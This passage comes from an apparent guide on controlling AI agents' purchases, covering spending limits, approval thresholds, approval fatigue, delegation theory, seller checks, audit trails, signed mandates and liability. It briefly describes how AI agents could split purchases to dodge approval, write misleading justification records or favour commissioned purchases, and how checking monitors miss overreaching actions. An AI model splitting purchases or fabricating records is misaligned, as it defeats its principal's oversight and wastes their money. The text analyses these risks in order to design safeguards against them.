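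Those token limits do not correspond to a fixed sum of money, because the price of a token varies by model. They can also allow small overruns, because the system can count the tokens a request used only after the reply arrives, and other requests may already be running by then.

A purchase with a quoted price avoids the second problem if the software sets the money aside before paying. Otherwise, twenty sub-agents could each see that $10 remains and spend $8, for a total of $160.

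The payment provider or the company that bills for the service should also enforce at least one limit. A limit in the agent's own software won't stop a thief who uses the account's stolen credentials without running the agent. Sugue (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that criminals using companies' language-model accounts have run up more than $100,000 in a single day. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts victims' losses in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. A daily limit on the account would not prevent such a theft, but it would cap the loss each day.

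The agent also needs a rule for handling failures. In auto mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code uses a second model to check risky actions and block those it classifies as dangerous. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the software stops the agent and turns to a person after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and ends the session if nobody is available. A similar rule for failed purchases would stop most retry loops long before they reached a spending limit.

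### Sizing a limit from the decision

A task's spending limit should never exceed the value of perfect information for the decision the task serves. In the supplier case, that value is $6,000.

That figure depends on the agent's estimate that the supplier has an 80% chance of being sound, which may be wrong. A principal who does not trust the estimate can use the most that perfect information could be worth at any probability. For a choice between acting and doing nothing, this is:

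ceiling = (gain × loss) / (gain + loss)

If a sound supplier would bring a gain of $10,000 and an unsound one a loss of $30,000, perfect information about the supplier is worth at most $7,500. It is worth that much when the supplier has a 75% chance of being sound. The principal can calculate this ceiling from the stakes alone, and usually knows the stakes better than the agent does.

The ceiling covers the full cost of the information, including delay, computing and the manager's time as well as the fee. In the supplier case, those other costs came to about $700, so at the agent's 80% estimate, the principal should never pay more than about $5,300 in fees. The limit should usually be lower, because the evidence on sale is worth less than certainty. The agent might sensibly buy a $400 background report and, if that flags the supplier, a second one for $500. A limit of $1,000 would cover both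 and leave $100 for small lookups.

A much lower limit can cost far more than it saves. With a $300 limit, the agent cannot buy the $400 report, which would leave the principal about $3,500 better off after its full cost. Over twenty suppliers, the principal would give up an expected $70,000 to save $8,000 in fees. The $1,000 limit is better unless the agent wastes the whole allowance on more than about five suppliers in six.

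A single limit for all tasks will also be wrong for many of them. If a contract has a tenth of the stakes, the ceiling falls to $750 and the background report is worth $460, less than its full cost of roughly $510. A principal with contracts of many sizes could set each limit at a fixed share of the ceiling. At the share used above, about 13%, the small contract would get a $100 limit, and the agent would correctly go without the report.

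The software should record every purchase it blocks and the gain the agent expected from it. Otherwise, the principal can see how much money the limit saved but not how it worsened the agent's decisions. If the agent expected large gains from the blocked purchases, or the budget has a high scarcity price, the limit is probably too low. The agent should also compare the cost of its plan with the limit before it starts, so it doesn't run out of money halfway.

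### What carries over from government purchasing

Governments faced the same problem with human buyers long before AI agents. In the United States, federal staff can make small purchases, called micro-purchases, under simplified rules and often with a government purchase card. A rule in the Federal Register (2025) raised the usual ceiling for these purchases from $10,000 to $15,000. The change took effect on 1 October 2025, according to the official *Table of effective dates for MPT and SAT*. For certain contingencies, the ceiling is $25,000 for contracts awarded and performed inside the country and $40,000 for those outside it. In its guide *FAR Thresholds Are Changing on October 1, 2025*, NCMBC told vendors to expect more small orders without formal competition.

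Formal competitive bidding for a $500 printer would cost more in staff time than it could save. The same reasoning applies to agents, though the amounts are much smaller. A three-minute review costs more than a hundred one-cent purchases.

Federal rules also forbid buyers to split a known requirement into smaller purchases to stay below a threshold. An official who needs $24,000 of equipment may not place two $12,000 orders to avoid the stricter procedure. Whether a human buyer has broken this rule depends partly on intent, and investigators can look for patterns such as two orders to the same vendor on the same day.

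Intent is a poor test for purchase splitting when an agent pays per request. If the agent needs 15,000 records at ten cents each, it makes 15,000 purchases because the seller charges for each record. It spends $1,500 in total, but no payment comes near a $100 approval threshold. An agent could also learn to split purchases without any plan to deceive, if its training rewarded it for finishing tasks without interrupting anyone.

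The software therefore has to add up all spending on the same decision and compare the total with the threshold. It should also keep a total for each seller, because the agent may describe one purchase as several unrelated tasks. Once the principal approves a total, the software can restart the count towards the next approval, but it should keep counting towards the hard limit.

Separation of duties is another old control. In a well-run office, one person requests a purchase, another approves it, and someone else checks the delivery and reconciles the account, so several people have a chance to catch a fraud or a mistake. Similarly, an agent can request a purchase while separate software approves it and confirms that the data arrived, but the approval step is not a safeguard if the agent can approve its own requests.

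Two copies of the same model separate these duties less well than two people do, since the copies may share blind spots and find each other's arguments persuasive. Anthropic guards against such persuasion in auto mode by showing the checking model the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. A model that checks purchases also needs to know what the agent believes, because the value of a report depends on those beliefs. The agent can state them as a few numbers on a form, which leaves less room for persuasion than a paragraph would.

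Some controls on employees' card spending do not work for AI agents. An employer can discipline a cardholder who breaks the rules, which deters others. A monthly review of the card statement may be enough for someone who makes a few dozen purchases a month, but the accounting agent spent $50,000 too quickly for such a review to stop it.

### When a purchase should need approval

Suppose some of an agent's purchases are unwanted, meaning that the principal would refuse them after a proper look. Review pays when:

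amount × chance the purchase is unwanted × chance the reviewer catches it > cost of review

Dividing by the two probabilities gives the approval threshold:

threshold = cost of review / (chance unwanted × chance caught)

If a review takes three minutes of a manager's time, it costs about $4. If 5% of purchases are unwanted and the reviewer catches 80% of those, the threshold is $4 / (0.05 × 0.80) = $100. If tired reviewers catch only 20%, the threshold rises to $400.

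This assumes that an unwanted purchase costs the principal exactly its price. A $5 query that reveals a planned takeover to a competitor might cost the principal $2,000. With the same probabilities, reviewing that query saves about $80 on average, twenty times what the review costs. Some purchases should therefore require approval at any price, such as queries that contain confidential details or payments that renew automatically.

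Waiting for approval also has a cost. If there is a 1% chance that the supplier withdraws its offer while a request sits in the manager's inbox, the expected loss is 1% of $6,600, or $66. Adding this to the cost of review raises the threshold from $100 to $1,750. A principal who can answer within minutes can set a much lower threshold than one who answers the next day.

Reviewers also refuse purchases they should have approved. Turning down the $400 background report forfeits about $3,500. If reviewers refuse one good request in a hundred, these mistakes cost about $33 per review and raise the threshold to about $930.

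The 5% will also vary between purchases. It may be below 1% for a vendor the agent has used for a year and 30% for one it found this morning. At 30%, a $4 review is worth its cost on any purchase above about $17. A principal with enough records can set a different threshold for each group of vendors.

### Approval fatigue

People who must approve many requests stop reading them. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, because they often ask permission before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

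If 5% of an agent's spending requests were unwanted, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 95%, so a high approval rate does not prove that a reviewer is careless. A better test is to insert a request that should be rejected and check whether the reviewer rejects it.

Anthropic ran a study of 1,053 paid professional testers, who thought it was about coding. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

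Putting these rates into the formula shows how much fatigue matters. The table keeps the $4 cost and the 5% chance that a purchase is unwanted:

| Reviewer | Share caught | Approval threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer in the example | 80% | $100 |
| Testers early in a session | 17% | $471 |
| All testers | 13.6% | $588 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $1,600 |

The rates may not transfer to purchases. The testers worked in a practice environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and a price is easier to read than a shell command. But a needless $50 report looks much less alarming than a command that deletes files. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish these figures, because it was explaining why it wanted to replace manual approval with its own automated check.

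A low threshold can cause the fatigue that makes it useless. Suppose an agent makes 190 purchases a week averaging $50 and another 10 averaging $1,000, and 5% of the spending in each group is unwanted. If a manager reviews all 200 and catches 5% of the unwanted spending, the reviews save about $49 and cost $800. If the manager reviews only the 10 largest and catches 80%, they save $400 and cost $40. (A tired manager who clicks without reading spends less than $4 of time on each request, but saves almost nothing by it.)

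People also switch off controls that interrupt them too often, so a principal who requires approval for every purchase may end up turning approvals off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and most of those rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed entirely.

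One remedy is for the agent to seek approval for a plan instead of each purchase. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may have rejected many plans because they preferred another approach, not because they saw a danger, but they were clearly reading them. A purchasing agent's principal could approve a list of questions, the sources the agent intends to use and a total budget, so that one careful decision covers dozens of small payments.

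Another remedy is to have a model do the first review. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed the testers. The testers caught six that it missed, so adding their reviews would have raised the total to only 89.6%. In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, auto mode blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. But it let through 17% of a set of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

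An automated check that cost one cent and caught 89% of unwanted purchases would be worth running on any purchase over about 22 cents. But Anthropic designed its check to recognise destruction and leaks, and a useless report from a reputable vendor is neither. A principal would therefore have to measure the catch rate on purchases before relying on the 89% figure.

### An agent with other preferences

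The approval formula treats unwanted purchases as occasional mistakes, but an agent may consistently favour some purchases, perhaps because its developer earns a commission on them. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) calculates how much a principal can still secure with a simple rule of accepting only proposals above a set standard. Beyhaghi and Cai call the shortfall, compared with the principal searching alone, the delegation gap.

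In the main model, the agent examines a fixed number of options, each drawn independently from the same distribution. An option may be worth different amounts to the principal and the agent. The agent proposes a single option, and the principal never sees the others. If the principal rejects the proposal, both get nothing, so the agent proposes the option it values most among those the principal would accept.

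Kleinberg and Kleinberg proved that there is always a standard that gives the principal, on average, at least half of what it would get by choosing the best of the same options itself. This holds however badly the agent's preferences conflict with the principal's. The principal can set the standard at the median of the best option's likely value, which is the level that the best option has an even chance of beating.

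The proof has two parts. Half the time, at least one option meets the standard, and the principal then gets at least that much. When an option exceeds the standard, there is at least an even chance that no other option meets it and the agent has to propose that one, so the principal also gets at least half of the value above the standard. Together, these amounts are at least half of what the best option is worth on average.

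The guaranteed share rises to about 63% if the agent's preferences are unrelated to the principal's and values vary continuously. If the principal can also see what the agent gains, it can demand more from proposals that benefit the agent more. The guaranteed share then approaches 74.5% as the number of options grows.

A worked case shows how the guarantee compares with what the rule might earn in practice. Suppose an agent examines five research plans, and each plan's net value to the principal is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. The table gives the principal's average result:

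| Rule | Agent's preferences are unrelated | Agent prefers the worst plan for the principal |
|---|---|---|
| Accept anything | $500 | $167 |
| Accept plans worth at least $600 | $738 | $681 |
| Accept plans worth at least $871 (the median rule) | $468 | $465 |
| Principal searches alone | $833 | $833 |

The median rule secures more than half of $833, as guaranteed, but it rejects every option half the time. The lower standard does much better here. The median rule is designed to work for any distribution, but a principal who knows roughly how the options vary can choose a standard that suits those options.

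The result depends on the principal being able to judge what a proposal is worth. This is hard to do for information, which the principal usually cannot inspect before paying. If the principal relies on the agent's estimate, the agent can report a figure above the standard. The principal therefore needs independent numbers, such as the stakes of the decision and the vendor's past accuracy.

The principal must also know how many options the agent examined. Kleinberg and Kleinberg suggest that this matters more than knowing what the agent stands to gain. The number is also easier to find out for a software agent than for a human one, because ordinary logs can record how many sellers the software contacted.

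In the main model, examining options is free. In a second version, each option has a known cost to investigate and a known chance of working out. The principal accepts only options whose reservation value meets the standard, and again gets at least half of the best possible result after costs. If the agent can investigate only some of the options, the guarantee falls to about 32%. The agent in this version weighs the search costs itself, but an agent spending its principal's money may not, so the acceptance rule needs a spending limit too.

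### A three-tier policy

Suppose a company's agent investigates about 20 suppliers a month, each with the stakes used above. It can buy small lookups for up to $1, a background report for $400 and a second firm's report for $500. Reviewing a request properly takes a manager 15 minutes, which costs $20. If 5% of purchases are unwanted and the reviewer catches 80% of those, the approval threshold is $500.

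| Tier | Which purchases | Who decides | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to $1 each, from listed sellers | A standing rule in the software | $20 per supplier |
| 2 | Larger purchases from listed sellers that keep the supplier's total at or below $500 | The agent, after it records which result would change the decision | $500 per supplier, including tier 1 |
| 3 | Anything that takes the total above $500, any new seller, and any query that reveals confidential details | A manager | $5,000 per supplier, including tiers 1 and 2 |

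The company also sets limits of $2,000 a day and $15,000 a month with its payment provider. Expected spending is about $10,800 a month, so the monthly limit leaves room for a busy period. The agent's authority expires every three months unless someone renews it.

For most suppliers, the agent makes a few lookups, buys the $400 report, and signs if the report is clear. It never contacts the manager. If the company had required approval for every report, the reviews would have cost $400 a month and prevented about $320 of unwanted spending.

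The first report flags about one supplier in four. A second report would bring the total to about $900, so the agent has to ask the manager for approval. In its request, the agent states the chance that the supplier is sound (30.8%), the chance that the second report will be clear (34.6%) and what the report is worth (about $690). After subtracting the fee and the cost of the manager's time, the expected gain is about $170. The manager may reasonably refuse if the supplier is in a hurry.

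If the agent gets stuck repeating a 50-cent lookup, the software stops it after 40 purchases. If it orders the $400 report twice by mistake, the second order takes the total past $500 and goes to the manager. A thief with the payment credentials could take $2,000 in a day, far less than $100,000.

The manager will see about five requests a month for second reports, few enough to read each one. At the assumed rates, a careful manager would refuse only about one every five months. The company could therefore learn very little from several months without a refusal about whether the manager is still reading the requests. To find out, it would have to submit a bad request on purpose, as Anthropic did.

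## Checking sellers and keeping an audit trail

An agent can stay within every spending limit and still pay the wrong seller, or pay again for data it already holds. To catch such mistakes, the agent's software has to make a few comparisons before and after each payment and record enough for someone else to repeat them.

Accounts departments have long used a three-way match to check suppliers' invoices before paying them. A clerk compares the purchase order, the record of what arrived and the invoice. If the company ordered ten chairs, the warehouse received nine and the invoice is for ten, the clerk holds the payment until someone explains the missing chair.

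An information purchase has the same three parts. The agent's request and the quote it accepted make up the order, the data is the delivery, and the charge takes the place of the invoice. But under x402 the agent pays before the data arrives, so nobody can compare all three until the money has gone. The agent therefore needs to make most of its checks before it pays:

| When | What to compare | What still gets through |
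|---|---|---|
| Before paying | The quoted price with the seller's listed price | A listed price that is too high |
| | The quote's expiry time with the clock | A bad offer that is still open |
| | The payee with the approved seller's details | An approved seller that has become dishonest |
| | The item with the agent's own past purchases | The same data under another name |
| After paying | The delivery with the request | Data that fits the request but is false |

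Ordinary code can make the first four comparisons without a language model. To find duplicates, the software should compare the seller, the item and the period the data covers. Buying the same annual filing twice wastes money, but a share price bought at 11:00 is not a duplicate of one bought at 10:00. The software should also search purchases by the principal's other agents.

The check on delivery works only if the request was specific. Chen and colleagues point out that an agent can pay the agreed price and then use figures from the wrong market. Software can catch this if the request named the market. If the delivery is wrong, the agent can ask for a refund and the software can block further payments to that seller, but a settled x402 payment is not reversed automatically.

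### How often agents pay dishonest charges

Chen and colleagues' November 2026 benchmark tests whether agents make these checks. The researchers gave 12 models, each with fixed settings, 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers and 76 research questions that needed live market data. The agents paid for data with real USDC. On the payment tasks, software compared completed payments with the sellers' quotes, the deliveries and the agent's expense report.

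In a typical payment task, the agent had to buy share prices and filings and use them to work out the combined value of several companies. Some sellers tried to cheat the agent, for example by quoting more than their listed price, asking for a second payment, imitating an approved seller or delivering the wrong item.

Of the 960 payment runs, 175 failed. Agents paid a repeat charge in 52 of 108 encounters (48%) and an above-list quote in 60 of 343 (17%). These two traps accounted for 112 of the 141 times a trap succeeded.

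In 110 of the 175 failed runs, the main fault was a duplicate payment or a payment above the list price, both of which software can easily detect. Code that checked receipts and list prices could have refused those payments, although some of the agents might then have failed in another way.

The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 declined all nine repeat charges it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same family, paid all nine. On the 26 tasks with dishonest sellers, GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 and GPT-6 Luna passed two. Sonnet passed every task about staying within a budget but only 27% of those with dishonest sellers, so staying within a budget is poor evidence that an agent will notice a bad charge.

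| Model | Payment tasks passed, of 80 | Traps that succeeded | Research score, of 100 | Cost per research question | Estimated waste per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 0.8% | 73.6 | $2.21 | $21.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 78 | 0% | 68.4 | $0.29 | $24.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78 | 0% | 65.2 | $0.47 | $26.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79 | 0% | 68.8 | $1.43 | $32.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 79 | 0.8% | 52.3 | $1.53 | $33.9 |
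| Claude Fable 5.1 | 72 | 2.4% | 62.9 | $2.36 | $37.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58 | 8.0% | 54.3 | $0.24 | $58.4 |
| Beam 1.0 | 61 | 13.2% | 41.8 | $0.14 | $58.7 |
| GLM 5.3 | 60 | 11.8% | 50.4 | $0.62 | $58.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 | 31.4% | 49.3 | $0.51 | $65.6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 56 | 18.3% | 43.5 | $2.70 | $66.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36 | 28.1% | 42.4 | $0.03 | $70.8 |

Careful buying did not require an expensive model. GPT-6.1 Sol fell for no traps at an average cost of $0.26 per payment task, compared with $0.44 for Sonnet.

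In one task, a seller asked both Opus and Sonnet to pay another $0.001 for a filing sheet. Opus refused and bought the sheet from a different seller for $0.010. Sonnet got the sheet by paying the repeat charge and spent $0.009 less on data than Opus, but its run failed. The failure matters despite the small sums because an agent that pays whenever a seller asks twice might do the same with a $400 report.

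### What the waste figure measures

The last column of the table looks like a measure of money lost to bad purchases, but most of it is something else. A failed payment task counts as entirely wasted, including what it cost to run the model. For a research question, the wasted share is the share of marks the answer missed, so an answer that scores 80 out of 100 wastes 20% of its cost. The researchers then assume that the principal divides its spending equally between the two kinds of work:

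waste per $100 = $50 × wasted share of payment costs + $50 × wasted share of research costs

Claude Fable 5.2 wasted 2.7% of its payment costs ($1.35) and 39.2% of its research costs ($19.60), or about $21 in total. Almost all of the $19.60 went to running the model, which made up most of the research spending for all 12 models. Fable's data purchases were only about $0.15 of the $50.

The measure misstates waste in several ways. It counts a whole run as waste over a duplicate charge of $0.001, even though Sonnet's runs cost $0.44 on average, over 400 times the overcharge. Whether a purchase counts as waste also depends on how the agent used it. On one question, two models paid $0.0075 each for identical hourly prices. GLM 5.3 then scored 87 and GPT-6 Luna scored zero, so the same purchase counts as mostly useful in one case and entirely wasted in the other. If an agent buys three unnecessary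 reports and then writes a perfect answer, the measure counts no waste.

The formula also gives more weight to expensive questions. GPT-6 Astra missed 31% of the marks on an average question, but its research waste comes to 65.5% because it spent the most on questions it answered badly. Some of that spending may have been sensible effort on hard problems.

The ranking also depends on the equal split. Fable has the lowest waste until payment tasks make up about 83% of spending, above which GPT-6.1 Sol wastes less. Even at an equal split, the uncertainty ranges for Fable, Sol and Opus overlap.

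A waste percentage doesn't show how much money was wasted. The published averages imply that Fable wasted about $69 over its 156 tasks and Luna about $5.50, because Luna was so cheap to run. The cost of each extra good answer is a more useful measure for a principal. On the research questions, Luna passed 18, Sol 38 and Fable 43. Moving from Luna to Sol costs about $1 per extra pass, and moving from Sol to Fable costs about $29. If a good answer is worth $10 and a bad one does no harm, Sol is the best choice of the three, although Fable has the lowest estimated waste percentage.

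The test has other limits. Each model attempted each task once, the budgets were tiny, and all the simulated sellers shared one receiving wallet, so an agent could not have spotted an impostor by its payment address. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the 12 models tested, also marked the research answers, though the researchers reviewed every mark by hand and DeepSeek came only ninth. The researchers work for BlockRun, which operates the gateway that connected the agents to the models, so the company has a commercial interest in the subject.

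The raw counts of accepted traps are more useful than the waste estimates. They support the researchers' advice to base each model's spending authority on its measured performance and to check receipts and prices before every payment.

### What a purchase record should hold

A receipt shows what the agent paid, but a reviewer also needs to know why the purchase looked worthwhile at the time. For the $400 background report in the supplier case, a full record might look like this:

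| When the entry is due | Entry | Supplier case |
|---|---|---|
| Before paying | Decision at stake | Sign with the supplier or decline |
| | Current belief and its basis | 80% likely to be sound, from past suppliers |
| | Result that would change the decision | A flag |
| | Estimated value and full cost | $4,600 against about $1,100 |
| | Alternatives | Sign now, or buy the second firm's report for $500 |
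| | Authority | $500 limit for this supplier |
| | Offer | Seller, item, listed price, quote and expiry time |
| At payment | Charge | Amount, payee, time, transaction number, and which agent paid |
| After delivery | What arrived | A copy of the report and the result of the delivery check |
| | Effect | Flagged, belief fell to 30.8%, agent declined to sign |
| Later | Outcome | Whether the supplier proved sound, if anyone finds out |

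The agent should write the first seven entries before it pays. Once it has read the report, it can easily produce a reason for buying it that may have played no part in the decision. The payment software can enforce this by withholding the money until these entries exist, then storing them where the agent cannot edit them.

This does not prevent misleading entries. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, describes an example in *Governmentwide Purchase Cards* (2008). A Department of Homeland Security employee had to compare prices before buying three computers for more than $8,000. A colleague wanted them from a particular vendor, so the employee asked that colleague to supply two higher quotes from other vendors. The file then contained the required alternatives, but nobody had looked for a better price. An agent could do the same, so the software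 should list every seller the agent contacted and every price it received, instead of relying on the agent's summary.

The agent should also record each purchase it considered and declined, because underspending otherwise leaves no trace. If an agent turns down the $400 report because it is 99% sure of the supplier, it should write down the 99% so the principal can later check whether such confidence was justified.

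Software can collect some of these entries automatically. Under x402, a seller states its price before the agent pays, so any quote without a matching payment is a declined purchase. But the agent may have decided not to ask for a quote, so for an important decision it should also list what it wanted to know and why it did not try to find out.

For a one-cent lookup, a full record would cost more than the data. The software can instead log just the payment and the standing rule that allowed it, and keep full records for purchases that justify them.

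### What a signed mandate proves

The principal's own records may not persuade a seller or a bank that disputes what the agent had permission to do. Google's payments protocol AP2 addresses this with mandates, digitally signed records of what an agent may buy or pay. Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets secure sign-in standards.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses a checkout mandate for what the agent buys and a payment mandate for how it pays. Each has an open form, which sets conditions in advance, and a closed form, which covers one specific purchase. If an agent buys the background report while the principal is away, the process runs like this:

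1. The agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate might allow a report on one named supplier, and the payment mandate might set a $500 budget and name a card. Both contain a cryptographic key that ties them to this agent, and both should expire as soon as the task allows.
2. A trusted surface, which is a screen run by ordinary code instead of a language model, shows the mandates to the principal, who approves them.
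3. The agent chooses a report. The seller replies with a signed checkout that sets out the item and the price.
4. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. Both contain a hash of the seller's checkout, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the item or the price.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, the company that supplies the means of payment. If the purchase meets the principal's conditions, the provider releases a payment credential.
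6. The agent sends this credential and the checkout mandates to the seller. The seller checks the purchase against the principal's conditions, and its payment processor checks that the credential is for this checkout.
7. The seller returns a checkout receipt, and the processor returns a signed payment receipt. If either rejects the purchase, its receipt gives the error.

A principal who is present can skip the open mandates and sign the closed ones directly. Either way, the credential provider and the seller see only the conditions they need to check. An agent may not present another open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the last attempt failed. This rule is meant to stop the agent from using one permission for several purchases.

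In a dispute, an investigator recalculates the hash from the seller's checkout, rechecks both mandates and confirms that each receipt refers to the right mandate. If everything matches, the records are evidence of what the principal approved and what each company saw. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes Mastercard's companion system, Verifiable Intent, which packages the principal's approval so that a bank, card network or seller can verify it without relying on another company's private logs.

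These records can prove that the principal authorised the purchase, but they don't show whether the information was accurate or worth buying. A $450 report that could not have changed the decision would pass every check above.

The proof is also only as good as the conditions the principal signed. The agent drafts them, and a busy principal might approve "business data, up to $5,000" without much thought. One company may also fill several or all of AP2's roles. If the company that runs the agent also checks the agent's mandates, the principal loses much of the benefit of an independent check.

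AP2 lets developers define new kinds of conditions, which a principal could use to connect the mandate to the purchase record. A condition might require the agent to attach a hash of the entries it wrote before paying. The hash would later show that nobody had changed those entries, but it would not show that the agent's estimates were good.

### Who answers for a bad purchase

The law already has rules for human agents who spend other people's money. Kolt sets out several from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative summary of American agency law. An agent must act only within the authority the principal gave it. It must make reasonable efforts to pass on facts the principal would want to know, including its own breaches of duty, and it must keep accounts and present them. In a dispute over whether the agent disclosed enough, the agent must show that it did.

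Human agents may usually appoint a subagent only in an emergency or if they reasonably believe the principal consents. The same question of consent arises when an AI agent gives another agent part of a search and some of the budget. The principal should therefore state whether the agent may do this, and the audit trail should show which agent made each payment.

These duties do not bind an AI agent directly. Under the Restatement, only a person or an organisation with legal capacity can be an agent, and software is neither. Even if the law changed, a court could not meaningfully fine an AI agent. Kolt also points out that researchers cannot yet reliably establish what an AI system knows, so a duty to disclose that knowledge is hard to apply. In practice, the principal or the developer has to build the duties into the software by setting limits it cannot exceed and requiring it to produce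 records.

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) in the US Senate on 21 July 2026 (Luitel, 2026, *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*). As introduced, the bill would generally require agents to record their actions in real time if their authority from a user is documented, limited and revocable. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop standards for verifying an agent's authority and keeping auditable records.

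Luitel argues that the bill leaves a gap between different companies' records. Suppose a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The agent's provider has the instruction, the shop has an order from the user's account, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction. Luitel suggests that every company involved should record the same reference number for the task, and that the shop should check the user's signed instructions before it completes the sale.

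In a February 2026 draft concept paper on the identity and permissions of AI agents, NIST asked how an agent can prove its authority, link that authority to a person and produce records that others can verify. But according to Luitel, the initial work would cover agents inside organisations and exclude those from untrusted outside sources. An agent that buys data from strangers would often look to the seller like one of these excluded agents.

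The AP2 specification does not settle whether the user, the agent's developer, the seller or the card issuer is accountable for an incorrect transaction, though AP2's overview raises the question. The specification also leaves open how long each company must keep the evidence and how anyone would retrieve it.

Mastercard's president, Ed McLaughlin, did not offer a rule either in an October 2026 interview. In *Mastercard wants AI agents to shop for you*, Umoh raises the case of an agent that stays within its budget but books a nonrefundable flight for the wrong date. McLaughlin responded by discussing prevention. He wants to know which agent is buying, who permitted it and what it may buy, and he wants a human to be able to refuse the purchase.

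Until a clearer rule exists, a principal should assume it will bear the cost of any purchase its agent was authorised to make. This hardly matters for lookups that cost a cent each. Before letting an agent buy $400 reports, the principal should get written confirmation of what the seller and the agent's provider will refund.

### What auditors find when they take a sample

Federal purchase cards show how often agencies lack adequate records even when the rules require them. In a 2008 audit, GAO took a random sample of purchases over $50 from data supplied by the five issuing banks. It then asked each agency to prove that someone had authorised the purchase and that someone other than the cardholder had received the goods.

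An estimated 41% of purchases failed at least one of these tests. For 15%, the agency could not show proper authorisation, and for 34% it could not show independent receipt. In a second sample, of purchases over $2,500, 48% failed. With samples of this size, each overall rate could be off by about ten percentage points.

Missing paperwork does not prove theft, but it makes theft easier to hide. One cardholder at the Department of Agriculture embezzled more than $642,000 over six years before a whistleblower reported it. A postmaster charged two online dating services to a government card for 15 months. Those were the only charges on the card's monthly statements, and the Postal Service authorised and paid every one.

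GAO's *Government Purchase Cards* (2017) looked at 300 small purchases from a population of more than 17 million made in the 2014 fiscal year. An estimated 22% had incomplete documents, with a margin of error of five percentage points:

| Document | Missing or inadequate |
|---|---|
| Receipt showing the date, item, price and quantity | 6% |
| Purchase request or prior approval | 12% |
| Supervisor's approval after the charge | 11% |
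| At least one of these | 22% |

The two audits tested different documents and different ranges of purchases, so the fall from 41% to 22% does not show that controls improved. The 2017 audit found little evidence of fraud or improper purchases.

The auditors found that one agency had an email request and approval, but the items and amount did not match the charge. Some supervisors approved purchases only after the auditors had asked to see the approval. Two agencies stored their approvals in a bank's system, which kept them for two years instead of the required three. An agent's software can prevent these problems by linking each approval to an exact amount, adding a timestamp that nobody can change, and keeping the approval for as long as the payment record.

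The Department of Veterans Affairs had a failure rate of 13%, compared with 23% at the Department of Defense. GAO suggests this may be because Veterans Affairs used an online system that tracks each purchase from start to finish. An agent's software can go further and block payment when an entry is missing.

The Department of the Interior let staff make most small purchases without a documented request or prior approval. GAO recommended requiring both, but the department refused, arguing that the effort would cost more than it saved. That may well be right for human buyers. The argument is much weaker for an agent because software can log a request at almost no cost, unless a language model has to write out its reasoning for the log.

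Later audits have found similar faults. NARA OIG's *Audit of NARA's Purchase Card Program* (2025) examined 49 high-risk purchases made by the National Archives in the 2024 fiscal year and found that 11 lacked adequate proof of receipt. Of 24 purchases from types of merchant that needed special permission, 19 had too little justification on file. One employee with a $5,000 limit paid a single merchant $3,209.77 and $2,584.94, one minute apart, for the same shipment. Because the auditors chose purchases that already looked risky, these rates can't be generalized to the Archives' other 11,000 or so transactions.

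A stated purpose can also be wrong. According to Federal Times' *Grassley grills Pentagon over improper use of government credit cards* (2024), the Pentagon's inspector general examined $242 million of spending that staff had labelled as pandemic response. An estimated $53 million of card purchases did not fit that label. VA OIG (2026), the inspector general for Veterans Affairs, found that medical facilities did not always document that they had tried to buy drugs from the department's main supplier, or research prices, before buying elsewhere. An agent could make similar mistakes by misstating which decision a purchase serves or skipping the list of alternatives.

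A principal can audit an agent in much the same way. The auditor should start from the payment provider's list of charges, as GAO started from the banks' data, because the agent's own log may omit some payments. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, an incorrect expense report was the main fault in ten runs.

Code can check every record for missing entries, so people need to review a sample only for what code can't check, such as whether the agent's 80% had any basis. The sample should be random if the principal wants to estimate a failure rate. If 5% of records are bad, a random sample of 10 will miss the problem about 60% of the time, and a sample of 60 about 5% of the time. At $20 per review, a quarterly audit of 60 records would cost $1,200, adding about 4% to the roughly $32,400 that the company in the three-tier example expects to spend each quarter.

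A simple random sample of all payments would consist mostly of one-cent lookups. GAO faced the same problem because purchases above $2,500 made up only 3% of transactions but 44% of the money, so it sampled those purchases separately. The company should likewise sample its $400 and $500 reports separately from its lookups. It should draw a third sample from the purchases its agent declined, which don't appear on bank statements.

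## Testing whether purchases track what the principal wants

An audit finds a bad purchase only after the agent has made it. A principal can also test the agent beforehand, on cases where the principal can work out the best purchase in advance. Checking that the agent completes the task and stays within its budget isn't enough, because it can do both while choosing its purchases poorly. An agent that bought the $400 background report on every supplier would usually reach a good decision within a $500 allowance, but it would waste $400 on every supplier so reliable that no report could change the decision.

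### Passing the task for the wrong reason

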